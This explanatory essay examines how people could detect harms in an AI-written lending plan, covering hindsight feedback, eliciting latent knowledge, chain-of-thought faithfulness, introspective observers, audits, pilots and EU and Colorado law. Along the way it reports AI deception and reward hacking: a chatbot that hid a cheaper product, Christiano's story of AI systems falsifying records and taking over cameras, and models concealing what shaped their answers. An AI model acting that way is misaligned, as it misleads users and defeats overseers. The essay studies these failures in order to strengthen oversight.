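Simulated consequences help only if they include the harm. In one example from *RLHS*, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 one met her requirement, and she bought it. During training, customers had learned only about the product they bought, so they had no reason to penalise a chatbot for hiding a cheaper one. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating.

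A simulation of the lender's plan could leave out the refused applicants in the same way. Because the manager is the user, the simulation might show her only the lender's accounts for a profitable year. Hindsight would have corrected a false profit forecast, but she would see that this one was right and probably rate the plan even higher than before.

To include the people refused, a developer would have to simulate every applicant and show the manager what happened to each group. With no records of how refused applicants fared, the developer would have to guess their outcomes. If refused applicants always found loans elsewhere in the simulation, training would favour plans that refuse them.

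The manager might also see the harm and accept it for the sake of profit. *RLHS* measures how well advice serves the person who receives it, so applying its method to a lending plan would require ratings from or on behalf of people who did not ask for the advice.

Farquhar and colleagues see hindsight feedback as a remedy for sycophancy but worry that it encourages multi-step reward hacking. For future systems more capable than people, they think it would be safer to keep foresight feedback and improve it with scalable oversight. Their concern is most convincing when a system acts many times and can influence what the reviewer later sees. It applies less to a single written plan whose results are predicted by a separate simulator, where the greater danger is that the simulation omits the people the plan would harm.

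### Waiting for real results

A developer could avoid the problems of simulation by waiting for a plan's real consequences. But the loans may take five years to repay, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 only about five months after Opus 4.6. By the time the lender knows how the loans turned out, it will probably have stopped using the model that wrote the plan. The results could still help train a later model if lending conditions haven't changed too much.

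*Future-as-Label* (2026) avoids the wait for results by training a model to forecast past events. The model receives only information from before each event, and its reward depends on what happened. A lender could use old loan records to train a model this way to predict which borrowers repaid. A better forecaster might help a reviewer judge a plan, but the records can't show the results of a plan that nobody adopted.

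Learning from real outcomes also means that some people suffer the bad ones. If someone is refused a loan, borrows elsewhere and loses her car, lowering the plan's score may protect later applicants but won't return her car. Outcome supervision is therefore easier to justify for advert wording, which a firm can change the next day, than for decisions about who gets a home loan. A firm can limit the damage by trying a plan on a small scale first.

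Real results can also have many causes. Suppose the lender's yearly profit varies by about $150,000 for reasons unrelated to the plan, such as changes in interest rates. The plan raises profit by $114,500, so one good year could easily be luck. If the years are independent, the lender would need about 14 years of results before the plan and 14 after it for the difference in average profit to reach twice its standard error (the typical size of its random error). Rewarding the system after one year would often reward or punish it for changes in interest rates.

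Finally, a system can make real results look better than they are. In a fictional story by Christiano, many AI systems search for plans that people will judge good in hindsight. Early on, a factory's system fabricates earnings reports and another system runs a Ponzi scheme. Customers find out months later, and people respond by using systems that avoid disapproval over longer periods. Eventually, machines take over cameras so that the pictures show happy people, and a defence system lets attackers seize a city as long as they help maintain the appearance of safety.

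In the story, waiting longer before giving a reward would expose the false earnings reports, but the delay stops helping once the systems control the records people use to judge them. The story is an argument rather than evidence, and it depends on systems corrupting those records on a huge scale without anyone stopping them. Outside auditors and customer complaints would make this harder. But a lender's results could mislead people even without tampering. For example, closing branches can raise the selection ratio simply because fewer people apply.

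## Can the system be made to reveal what it expects the plan to do?

The AI system that wrote the lender's plan may expect it to exclude migrants even if the manager doesn't. The system has learned from a lot of text how often recent migrants move and where they bank, and it may have put these facts together while writing the plan. If so, the manager could learn the consequences from the system instead of working them out herself.

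### The diamond and the camera

Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it knows *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that an AI system runs to protect a diamond.

The system's predictor takes the camera's pictures so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches many sequences and carries out one whose predicted pictures people would like. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief and another might leave a fake diamond on the pedestal, but both would produce pictures that look the same.

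The predictor must represent the swap somewhere in its calculations to predict the pictures correctly in the second case. In this sense it "knows" about the swap, whether or not it is trying to deceive anyone. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on having more sensors than the system can fool.

People would rather ask the system whether the diamond is still there. The simplest way is to add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's calculations. They train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the right answer, and hope it stays honest when they aren't sure.

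### Two ways to answer the same question

The manager would ask, "Who will no longer be served?" Suppose developers train a reporter on lending plans that reviewers understand completely. One plan closes the only branch on an island, and the developers reward the reporter for answering "islanders who need a branch."

It could learn to give that answer in two ways. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter a *direct translator* if it puts the model's own predictions into terms people use. A *human simulator* instead reports what a person who saw the plan would believe.

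| Plan | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Close the island's only branch | Islanders who need a branch | Islanders who need a branch |
| Apply the lender's three rules | More than half of group B | Applicants likely to default or cost too much |

Both reporters get the highest ratings on the island plan and every other plan that reviewers understand, so training on those ratings doesn't favor the honest one. On the lender's plan, the human simulator's answer matches what the manager already thinks, so she'll probably find it convincing.

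Reviewers' mistakes give the human simulator a further advantage in training. If reviewers mislabel 20 of 1,000 training answers, a direct translator with perfect predictions matches 980 labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000.

The system's predictions may also be hard to translate into human concepts. The predictor might record what occupies each point in space, whereas people think of the diamond as being in the vault or in a thief's bag. Similarly, the lender's system could describe applicants by hundreds of features, none of which corresponds to "recent migrant".

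The Alignment Research Center later ran a prize for solutions. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state. The center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter whose answers vary only among stories a person would find believable.

These arguments show only possible results of training, which may not be the usual ones. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. They still find it plausible that training on easy questions would work, because the model already understands the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer.

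### Thoughts the system never had

The SmartVault chooses its actions by predicting their results. A language model, however, can recommend the residence rule because old lending manuals did, without predicting who will be refused. In that case, even a perfectly honest reporter would have no forecast to pass on.

In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, Wentworth (2022) fears that an AI system could wipe out humanity as a side effect of some other project, much as people wiped out the Hawaii chaff flower. In his account, they killed it off by building nearby and probably hardly thought about it. An overseer who searched the system's thoughts for a plan to kill people would find nothing, and would have to predict the side effect without the system's help.

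One commenter on the essay, leogao, separated harm a system intends, harm it foresees but doesn't care about, and harm it doesn't foresee. A solution to ELK would expose the harm the system foresees but doesn't care about. It wouldn't help with harm the system doesn't foresee, whether because the system was careless or because nobody could have known.

But a consequence the system hasn't considered may be easy for it to work out. When the manager asks who will no longer be served, the system may connect addresses with migration for the first time. If it has the applicants' records and knows which group each applicant belongs to, it can count how many people in each group the plan refuses. Its answer is then a new forecast, and the accuracy of that forecast depends on the system's ability and data as well as its honesty.

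Buck Shlegeris made a similar reply to Wentworth. He suggested asking the system whether people would be happy with the outcome of each action it proposes, every five minutes if necessary. He expects a system to be able to answer correctly long before it can do catastrophic damage, so a wrong answer from a system that dangerous would probably be deliberate. Deliberate deception involves thinking about deception, which tools that read a model's internals might detect.

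Wentworth answered that organisations may never ask, and that nobody knows how to train a model to look up the answer in its own knowledge, which is the ELK problem. He also thinks people won't know which questions to ask. In the lender's case, the system could truthfully answer yes to Shlegeris's question, because the manager will be happy with the outcome. She'll see higher profits and never meet the people who were refused loans.

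She could instead ask which people outside the firm would object to the plan if they understood it. The answer might mention migrants, but it might also include 50 other objections, and she would have to decide which matter. Wentworth expects the same problem when people ask a system what to ask, because they still have to judge its answer.

Another commenter proposed rewarding a model for criticisms that leave people unhappy with a plan's likely outcome. This would encourage the model to look for neglected consequences, but the commenter acknowledged that it would also encourage making good plans sound bad.

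A commenter argued that a very capable system might track every important consequence without prompting. Wentworth replied only "Lazy data structures", referring to a programming technique in which a program calculates a value only when something needs it. In the same way, a system told to raise profits needs to know who will default but may never need to know who has recently migrated.

### Reading the model's reasoning

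Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If the lender's system wrote there that its rules would mostly refuse migrants, anyone who read it would learn what the plan left out. But the reasoning may not include everything that shaped the plan.

In a common test, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment with multiple-choice questions in which, when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Both models came out in early 2025, and answering a multiple-choice question that contains a hint is not much like writing a business plan.

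Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested a situation closer to the lender's. They asked 15 open-weight models (models anyone can download) for help with decisions such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each model also received information about the user's preferences, either in the request or in material from a tool. In some cases a summary stated the preference plainly, and in others the model had to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history. An AI judge then checked whether the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference.

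Across all the models, between 43 and 58 per cent of answers followed the preference in each condition. But every model disclosed its decision less often when the preference came through a tool or had to be inferred than when it was in the request. The gap in disclosure rates between the request and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points.

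Suppose 50 of 100 answers are tailored to the preference. If the reasoning discloses this for 30 of them (60 per cent), the other 20 go undisclosed. If it discloses this for only 10 (20 per cent), 40 go undisclosed.

An adviser that could read the manager's email would learn her preferences in the way these models disclosed least often. It might infer from her complaints about branch queues that she'd rather not serve people who need help, then recommend the cost rule without recording why. The exact disclosure rates are uncertain because a second AI judge found more disclosure in every model than the first did, but both found the same main pattern.

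Researchers have also tested whether models need the reasoning they write. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes removing one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models on two tasks, judging sentiment and solving maths problems. For general-purpose models, fewer than 18 per cent of the sentences were necessary to the answer, perhaps partly because the tasks were easy. Two models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, relied much more on the reasoning they wrote. Yet R1 is the model that acknowledged only 39 per cent of the hints. A model can therefore depend on the reasoning it writes and still leave out something else that influenced its answer.

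So if the reasoning mentions an exclusion, the manager has good grounds to investigate. If it doesn't, she has learned little.

She might also use the reasoning to predict how the system would treat a slightly different applicant. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this with three small models, mostly on predictions from people's records, such as whether a patient has diabetes. Other models guessed what the small model would answer about a similar person, with and without its reasoning about the first person. The researchers scored the reasoning as

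(accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the reasoning raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, it scores 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. The original models scored between 29.8 and 38.4 per cent, so their reasoning was informative on the whole. But when the difference between the two people changed the model's answer, reading the reasoning made the guesses 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate. A manager who wants to know what gets an applicant refused is asking about those cases.

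Training the models to reason more briefly makes them cheaper to run, but it also lowered the score significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models' answers became less consistent. Their reasoning still usually revealed when a planted influence had changed an answer, except when it had been shortened very heavily.

Greater capability may be a bigger threat to monitoring than shorter reasoning is. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) cites work by OpenAI, which itself develops AI models, for the claim that reasoning appears to be getting harder to monitor as models become more capable.

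### Training a model to report on itself

Developers usually train models to be accurate about the world, not about their own behaviour. They can also train a model to confess to misconduct or to imitate examples of honest answers. Such training can reduce lying, but a model that isn't lying can still describe its own actions wrongly.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* adds a separate role, the observer, to an existing model, Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the weights of the assistant that talks to users, and it only answers questions about that assistant. In some training examples, it predicted what the assistant would do with a request. In others, the assistant had a hidden instruction to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the resulting behaviour without seeing the instruction. Later training rewarded the observer for predicting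 how the assistant's behaviour would change if someone edited the request.

They then compared several ways of detecting bad behaviour in five evaluations, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. Each method's score is the chance that it rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| Method | Average score |
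|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| Training on examples of honesty | 0.864 |
| A different model reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| A decoder reads the assistant's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

Simply asking did much better than guessing. Two larger models that were given the observer's training data but did not share the assistant's weights scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This is good evidence that the observer drew on information inside the model that other models could not learn from the same examples. However, the results come from one model, and the test of cheating on programming tasks had only 40 cases.

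A detector with a high score can also raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 lending plans contain a hidden exclusion, and a detector catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. The lender would have to investigate 107 plans, 99 of which contain no hidden exclusion.

This training partly avoids the ELK problem because the rewards depend on what the assistant did, not on what a reviewer believes it did. A question about who will be refused is different because the answer depends on the applicants. Developers could train an observer on invented applicants whose details they know, but its honesty might not carry over to real ones.

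An observer may be more useful for finding out how the assistant arrived at the plan. The manager could ask the observer whether the assistant would still have recommended the residence rule if she had also asked for fair access to loans. The answer would help show which of the three routes the assistant took, and she could check it by making that request to the assistant.

### Inspecting the model's internals

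The decoder in the table is an *activation oracle*, a model that answers questions about another model's activations, which are the numbers that other model calculates while processing text. An oracle can reveal something the other model didn't write down. But it can also miss information in the activations, and it may give a plausible answer that they don't support.

Developers already use internal evidence when they audit models. Anthropic, for instance, examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity as well as its words for signs that it suspected a test. Those auditors knew what they were looking for, but to do the same for the lender, an auditor would first have to think of migrants. Finding that the model had represented migrants while writing the plan would suggest that it could have mentioned them, but not that it left them out on purpose.

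In some alignment audits, auditors look for hidden aims, which are goals that a model pursues but its developer did not intend. Researchers can test the auditors by giving a model a secret aim and seeing whether the auditors find it, although a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Even a perfect audit of this kind could clear the lender's system, because there is no hidden aim to find if the system pursues only what the manager asked for. The lender would still refuse most of group B if it followed the system's plan.

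The UK government's AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits about how long such methods will keep working. Its paper *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that current methods largely work well on today's systems, but rely on features that future systems may lack, such as reasoning in readable text. It identifies more than 20 ways oversight could get worse. For example, developers could switch to models that reason entirely in internal numbers, leaving the manager no written reasoning to read.

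The experts disagreed about whether such models will take over and whether honesty learned in training will last in real use. The institute also warns that developers don't routinely measure many of the features that oversight depends on, so they could lose some without noticing.

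## What can an organisation check before and after it adopts a plan?

The lender can check much of its plan without asking the AI system. It can run the rules on records it already has, try them at one branch, and monitor the results once they apply everywhere. The hardest thing to find out is how the people it refuses would have handled a loan.

### Running the plan on past applicants

The manager could begin by listing the people the lender serves now and those it would serve under the plan. Applying the three rules to the 10,000 applicants leaves 6,369. She should compare the plan with the list of people served now, because a count of future applicants would leave out anyone who stops applying when a branch closes.

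An analyst can then work out each group's acceptance rate under all the rules together. This gives the selection ratio of 0.58, which can't be found by checking each rule separately. If the ratio is low, the analyst can look for a milder version of the plan. Three rules make eight combinations, counting the one with no rules, so comparing profit and ratio for each takes minutes. Twenty rules make more than a million combinations, so a computer would have to search them.

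Changing one characteristic at a time helps explain individual refusals. Suppose a refused applicant has lived at her address for two years. The analyst changes this to four years, leaves everything else alone and runs the rules again. If the applicant now gets the loan, the residence rule was the reason for the refusal. Changing only her name would not have shown this.

The test misses anyone who fails more than one rule, because they would still be refused after one characteristic was changed. If the rules are independent, it misses 196 of the 1,897 people refused in group A (10 per cent) and 469 of the 1,734 in group B (27 per cent). An analyst who counted only the verdicts that changed would underestimate the plan's effect, especially on group B.

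People likely to be refused can also explain things that the records leave out. Recent migrants might tell the lender that they move often because landlords offer them only short leases, or that several relatives share one phone and one app account. The lender could then check whether rent payment history predicts repayment as well as years at one address does. But the manager has to think of inviting migrants, and she can ignore what they tell her.

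### When nobody has recorded the groups

Many firms have no data on which demographic groups their applicants belong to, so analysts estimate group membership. One common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates an applicant's race or ethnicity from their surname and neighbourhood.

Suppose 30 per cent of the population belongs to group B, along with 60 per cent of people who share the applicant's surname and 50 per cent of her neighbours. The method works with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

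odds of group B = (surname odds × neighbourhood odds) / population odds.

The odds that she belongs to group B are (1.5 × 1) / 0.43, or 3.5 to 1, which is a 78 per cent chance. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. The analyst can count her as 0.78 of a person in group B and 0.22 of a person in group A, then add up the fractions for everyone.

Mistakes in estimating applicants' groups can hide part of a gap in acceptance rates. Suppose the lender wrongly places 600 people from each group in the other. If the mistakes are unrelated to the rules, the apparent acceptance rates are 70.3 per cent for group A and 48.3 per cent for group B. The ratio of B's rate to A's then appears to be 0.69 instead of 0.58. Mistakes that are related to the rules could raise or lower the ratio.

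Surnames don't reliably show who is a migrant, because a family that arrived last year may share a name with one that arrived a century ago. A voluntary, anonymous survey would be more direct, but people who distrust the lender may not answer it.

EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, which can prevent a firm from testing for the discrimination it is supposed to avoid. Article 4a of the AI Act, in force since July 2026, partly addresses this. It allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*). They may do so only if they protect people's rights and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough.

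### How large should a pilot be?

In a pilot, the lender applies the plan to some applicants or branches before the rest. A pilot can show things that past records can't, such as how staff treat awkward cases and whether people stop applying. The lender can also use it to measure the gap between groups if its old records don't cover everything the rules depend on.

The smaller the gap, the more people the pilot needs. Researchers often aim for 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level. This means that a real gap of the expected size has an 80 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant result, and that if there were no gap, such a result would appear only 5 per cent of the time. If the two groups' true rates are p and q, the number of people needed in each group is about

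7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

| What the pilot should detect | True rates | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of all three rules | 72.9% and 42.2% | 37 |
| Effect of one rule | 90% and 75% | 97 |
| A five-point gap in acceptance | 72.9% and 67.9% | about 1,300 |
| A two-point gap in acceptance | 72.9% and 70.9% | about 7,900 |
| A one-point gap in defaults | 5% and 4% | about 6,700 |

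At a branch with the lender's usual mix of applicants, about 120 applicants would include 37 from group B, so a small pilot could reveal the problem with the original plan. But detecting a two-point gap with groups of equal size would take more than twice as many people as group B contains. Even if the lender used all 10,000 applicants, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 2.8 points or more.

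A pilot that finds no significant gap may be too small to detect one. With 37 people per group, it would detect a ten-point gap only about 15 per cent of the time. Comparing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm. If the lender makes ten independent comparisons and no gap exists in any of them, it has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. It can reduce this risk by using a significance level of 0.5 per cent for each comparison, but it would then need 63 people per group instead of 37 to detect the plan's effect.

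The rules could easily pass a pilot at a branch in an area where few migrants live. A three-month trial at any branch would end long before most borrowers had repaid or defaulted, and one lender's pilot cannot show what happens when its competitors adopt the same rules.

### What would the refused applicants have done?

Researchers call the lack of repayment records for refused applicants the *selective labels* problem, because the outcome (the label) exists only for people the decision-maker selected. The lender could see the same apparent success, with 97 per cent of accepted clients repaying, whether 60 or 95 per cent of the refused applicants would have repaid.

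The lender used to accept everyone, so its old records show how people who fail the three rules repaid their loans. But this evidence gets older every year that the rules stay in place. If recent migrants' incomes rose after the lender stopped lending to them, its records would never show that they had become better borrowers.

The lender could keep its evidence up to date by accepting some applicants at random from those who fail the rules. Suppose it gives loans to 10 per cent of the applicants who fail, or about 363 people, of whom about 173 are in group B. If 80 per cent of those 173 repay, the lender can estimate that between about 74 and 86 per cent of all the group B applicants who fail the rules would have repaid. The choice has to be random, because if staff picked the most promising applicants, the whole group would look more likely to repay than it is.

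Applicants who fail the rules cost the lender about $32 each on average, so lending to 363 of them would reduce its profit by about $11,450, a tenth of what the plan adds. Accepting only 1 per cent would cut the cost to about $1,150, but only about 17 of those accepted would be from group B, so the margin of error would grow from 6 percentage points to about 19.

The trial loans would also harm borrowers who default. The lender could make these loans smaller, or exclude people whose income plainly can't cover the repayments, but it would then learn nothing about the people it excluded. It would also have to explain to two almost identical applicants why only one got a loan. Even with random acceptance, the lender would learn nothing about people who never apply.

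### Does a person's approval add protection?

After these checks, someone still has to approve the plan. *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), from the British government's Government Communications, warns that a person who reviews an AI system's output needs enough time, expertise and authority to challenge it. In one of its hypothetical cases, a hiring manager has to check an AI tool's scores for job applications. She changes no scores, because each comes with a short, plausible-sounding explanation and she assumes her employer wouldn't have provided an unreliable tool.

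The toolkit cites research on judges who received algorithmic bail recommendations, in which 90 per cent of human overrides added bias instead of reducing it. This figure is second-hand, and a bail recommendation is far simpler than a business plan, but the finding suggests that a reviewer can do harm by rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* collects evidence on why people accept bad advice. In the studies it reviews, chatbot users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers assumed that an AI agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. People who had to approve one action after another stopped paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue.

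The paper's central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. An operator gets less practice as a machine does more, and so is least prepared in the rare emergencies when the operator has to step in. An analyst who no longer designs lending rules may likewise get worse at spotting bad ones.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper answers that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while it works. This answer is less convincing for a written plan, which the manager can take home and read. But if she has 400 plans to approve and six minutes for each, she is closer to the position of someone supervising an agent.

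The paper proposes remedies from research on automation, although it does not test them itself. Several suit the lender:

- The manager writes down which groups to compare before she sees the plan, so that its framing can't influence her choice.
- Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the plan's profits reviews it.
- The lender records how long reviews take. If they get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers may have stopped reading carefully.
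- A colleague occasionally plants a known flaw in a plan to see whether the reviewer finds it.

Planting flaws in a plan is the most direct way to test a reviewer. Someone who misses half of all hidden exclusions has only a 3 per cent chance of catching five in a row. But the colleague can plant only the kinds of flaw they know about, so a reviewer might pass every test and still miss an exclusion that nobody at the firm had thought of. Monitoring staff this closely is also surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and managers could misuse the results to judge performance.

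### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A firm that uses one will have to assign people with the necessary training and authority to oversee it. They must be able to understand its output, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. Before first using such a system, a lender must also assess its impact on fundamental rights. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, how they could be harmed, who will oversee the system, and what the lender will do if something goes wrong.

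Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including those for credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent guide to the changes, explains that the technical standards and the bodies meant to assess compliance were not ready. The new dates are fixed, so a further delay in the standards would not automatically postpone them.

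Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that systems already in use before the relevant date come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly. A private lender that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties as long as it does not change the design significantly.

The Act may not cover the lender's plan, because the AI system recommended three rules but didn't assess any applicant, and a clerk could apply the rules by hand. However, an AI system used in employment can still be high-risk when a person makes the final decision. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidance considers how much influence the system actually has. If regulators took the same approach to credit, the lender's system would count as having a great deal of influence, though over a policy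 rather than a decision about any one person.

### What Colorado requires

Colorado nearly required the kind of check that would expose the plan. Its 2024 AI law would have made firms assess the impact of high-risk systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state repealed that law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 (Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026).

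The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers lending. It applies to technology that processes personal data and produces output used to make, guide or assist a decision "concerning an individual". Firms must tell people that they use such technology. If the technology materially influences a decision against someone, the firm has 30 days to explain the technology's role in plain language. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overturn the decision, and look at the relevant evidence rather than simply defer to the system.

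These rights help someone whose records contain errors, but the residence rule relies on accurate records. A refused applicant could ask for a review, and a careful reviewer might confirm that she had lived at her address for one year and that the rule requires three. Hundreds of people in group B could go through the same process without anyone calculating the ratio of 0.58. The law also exempts marketing decisions, so it would not cover a plan that stopped advertising in districts where many migrants live.

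As with the EU's rules, the lender's plan may fall outside the law because it is not about an individual, but software that applied the three rules to each application might be covered. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) notes that a firm using another company's technology keeps its own duties for the decisions it makes, so the lender couldn't pass those duties on to its supplier.

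It is unclear when enforcement will begin. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and a court order now covers both that law and its replacement. Under the order, the attorney general will not act on violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request to block enforcement, or in the 14 days after the ruling. When Jones Walker wrote on 26 October 2026, the attorney general had not finished the detailed rules, so the period in which xAI must make that request had not begun.

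The attorney general has also said enforcement will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date firms must start complying. If the attorney general keeps the promise, an unintended exclusion like the lender's would be a low priority.

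Many other recent state laws address different problems. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) divides the best-known ones into laws on the safety of the most advanced models, such as those in California, New York and Illinois, and laws on particular uses, such as chatbots and deepfakes. From 2028, the Illinois law will require large developers to have yearly independent audits of their safety practices. Those audits would not cover which loan applicants a lender refuses.

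### Are audits and monitoring enough?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations can control AI much as they have controlled earlier technologies. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because firms have to redesign their work before they gain much from a new invention. For example, factories took nearly 40 years to benefit from electricity, and only after owners rearranged them around production lines.

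"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are costly. It cites a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, most of which relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One exception, a tool for predicting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), shows why caution makes sense. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

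Narayanan and Kapoor favour regular audits, monitoring that alerts people to unusual events, and automatic limits like those that halt trading when a market falls too fast. They don't want a person to approve every AI decision, because that person either approves decisions without properly checking them or slows the firm so much that less careful competitors win. The lender could set an automatic limit that suspended its rules whenever group B's acceptance rate fell below a set level, and keep the old policy ready so it could switch back the same day.

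Monitoring suits the lender because nobody has to foresee the exclusion, as long as the lender records the right groups. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance plays too large a part. If the same is true of business plans, even an excellent AI reviewer would leave a lot of uncertainty, and the lender would have to watch the results anyway.

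But slow adoption protects people less when the AI system only writes the plan. A bank that might take years to trust a language model with individual loan decisions could adopt the residence rule in an afternoon, because its software can already check how long someone has lived at an address. Even with the simple, familiar methods that Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring, an organisation can carry out a plan that nobody has examined properly.

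They also expect market forces to do much to discourage badly controlled AI, since it makes too many mistakes to be profitable. But the lender's plan is profitable because other people bear its costs. They recognise this problem in the history of unsafe factories and mines, where conditions improved once regulation made companies pay for the harm. Neither Colorado's new law nor the current federal rules on credit would clearly make the lender pay.

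Audits also become harder to staff as the number of plans grows. Suppose an audit of a whole plan takes an analyst two days. Ten plans a year would take 20 days, but 400 would take 800 days, which is a year's work for nearly four full-time analysts. The lender could audit one plan in ten, but if it chose them at random, it would miss nine out of ten harmful plans on average. Software could do much of the arithmetic, leaving analysts to decide which groups to compare and whether a gap is justified.

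Monitoring the lender's overall results takes about the same amount of work however many plans it adopts. But if it adopts 20 plans in one quarter and the selection ratio falls from 0.85 to 0.65, the lender won't be able to tell from the overall results which plan was responsible, and the cause may be a combination of several. Introducing the plans one at a time would make the cause easier to find, but with a month of monitoring for each, this would take 20 months.
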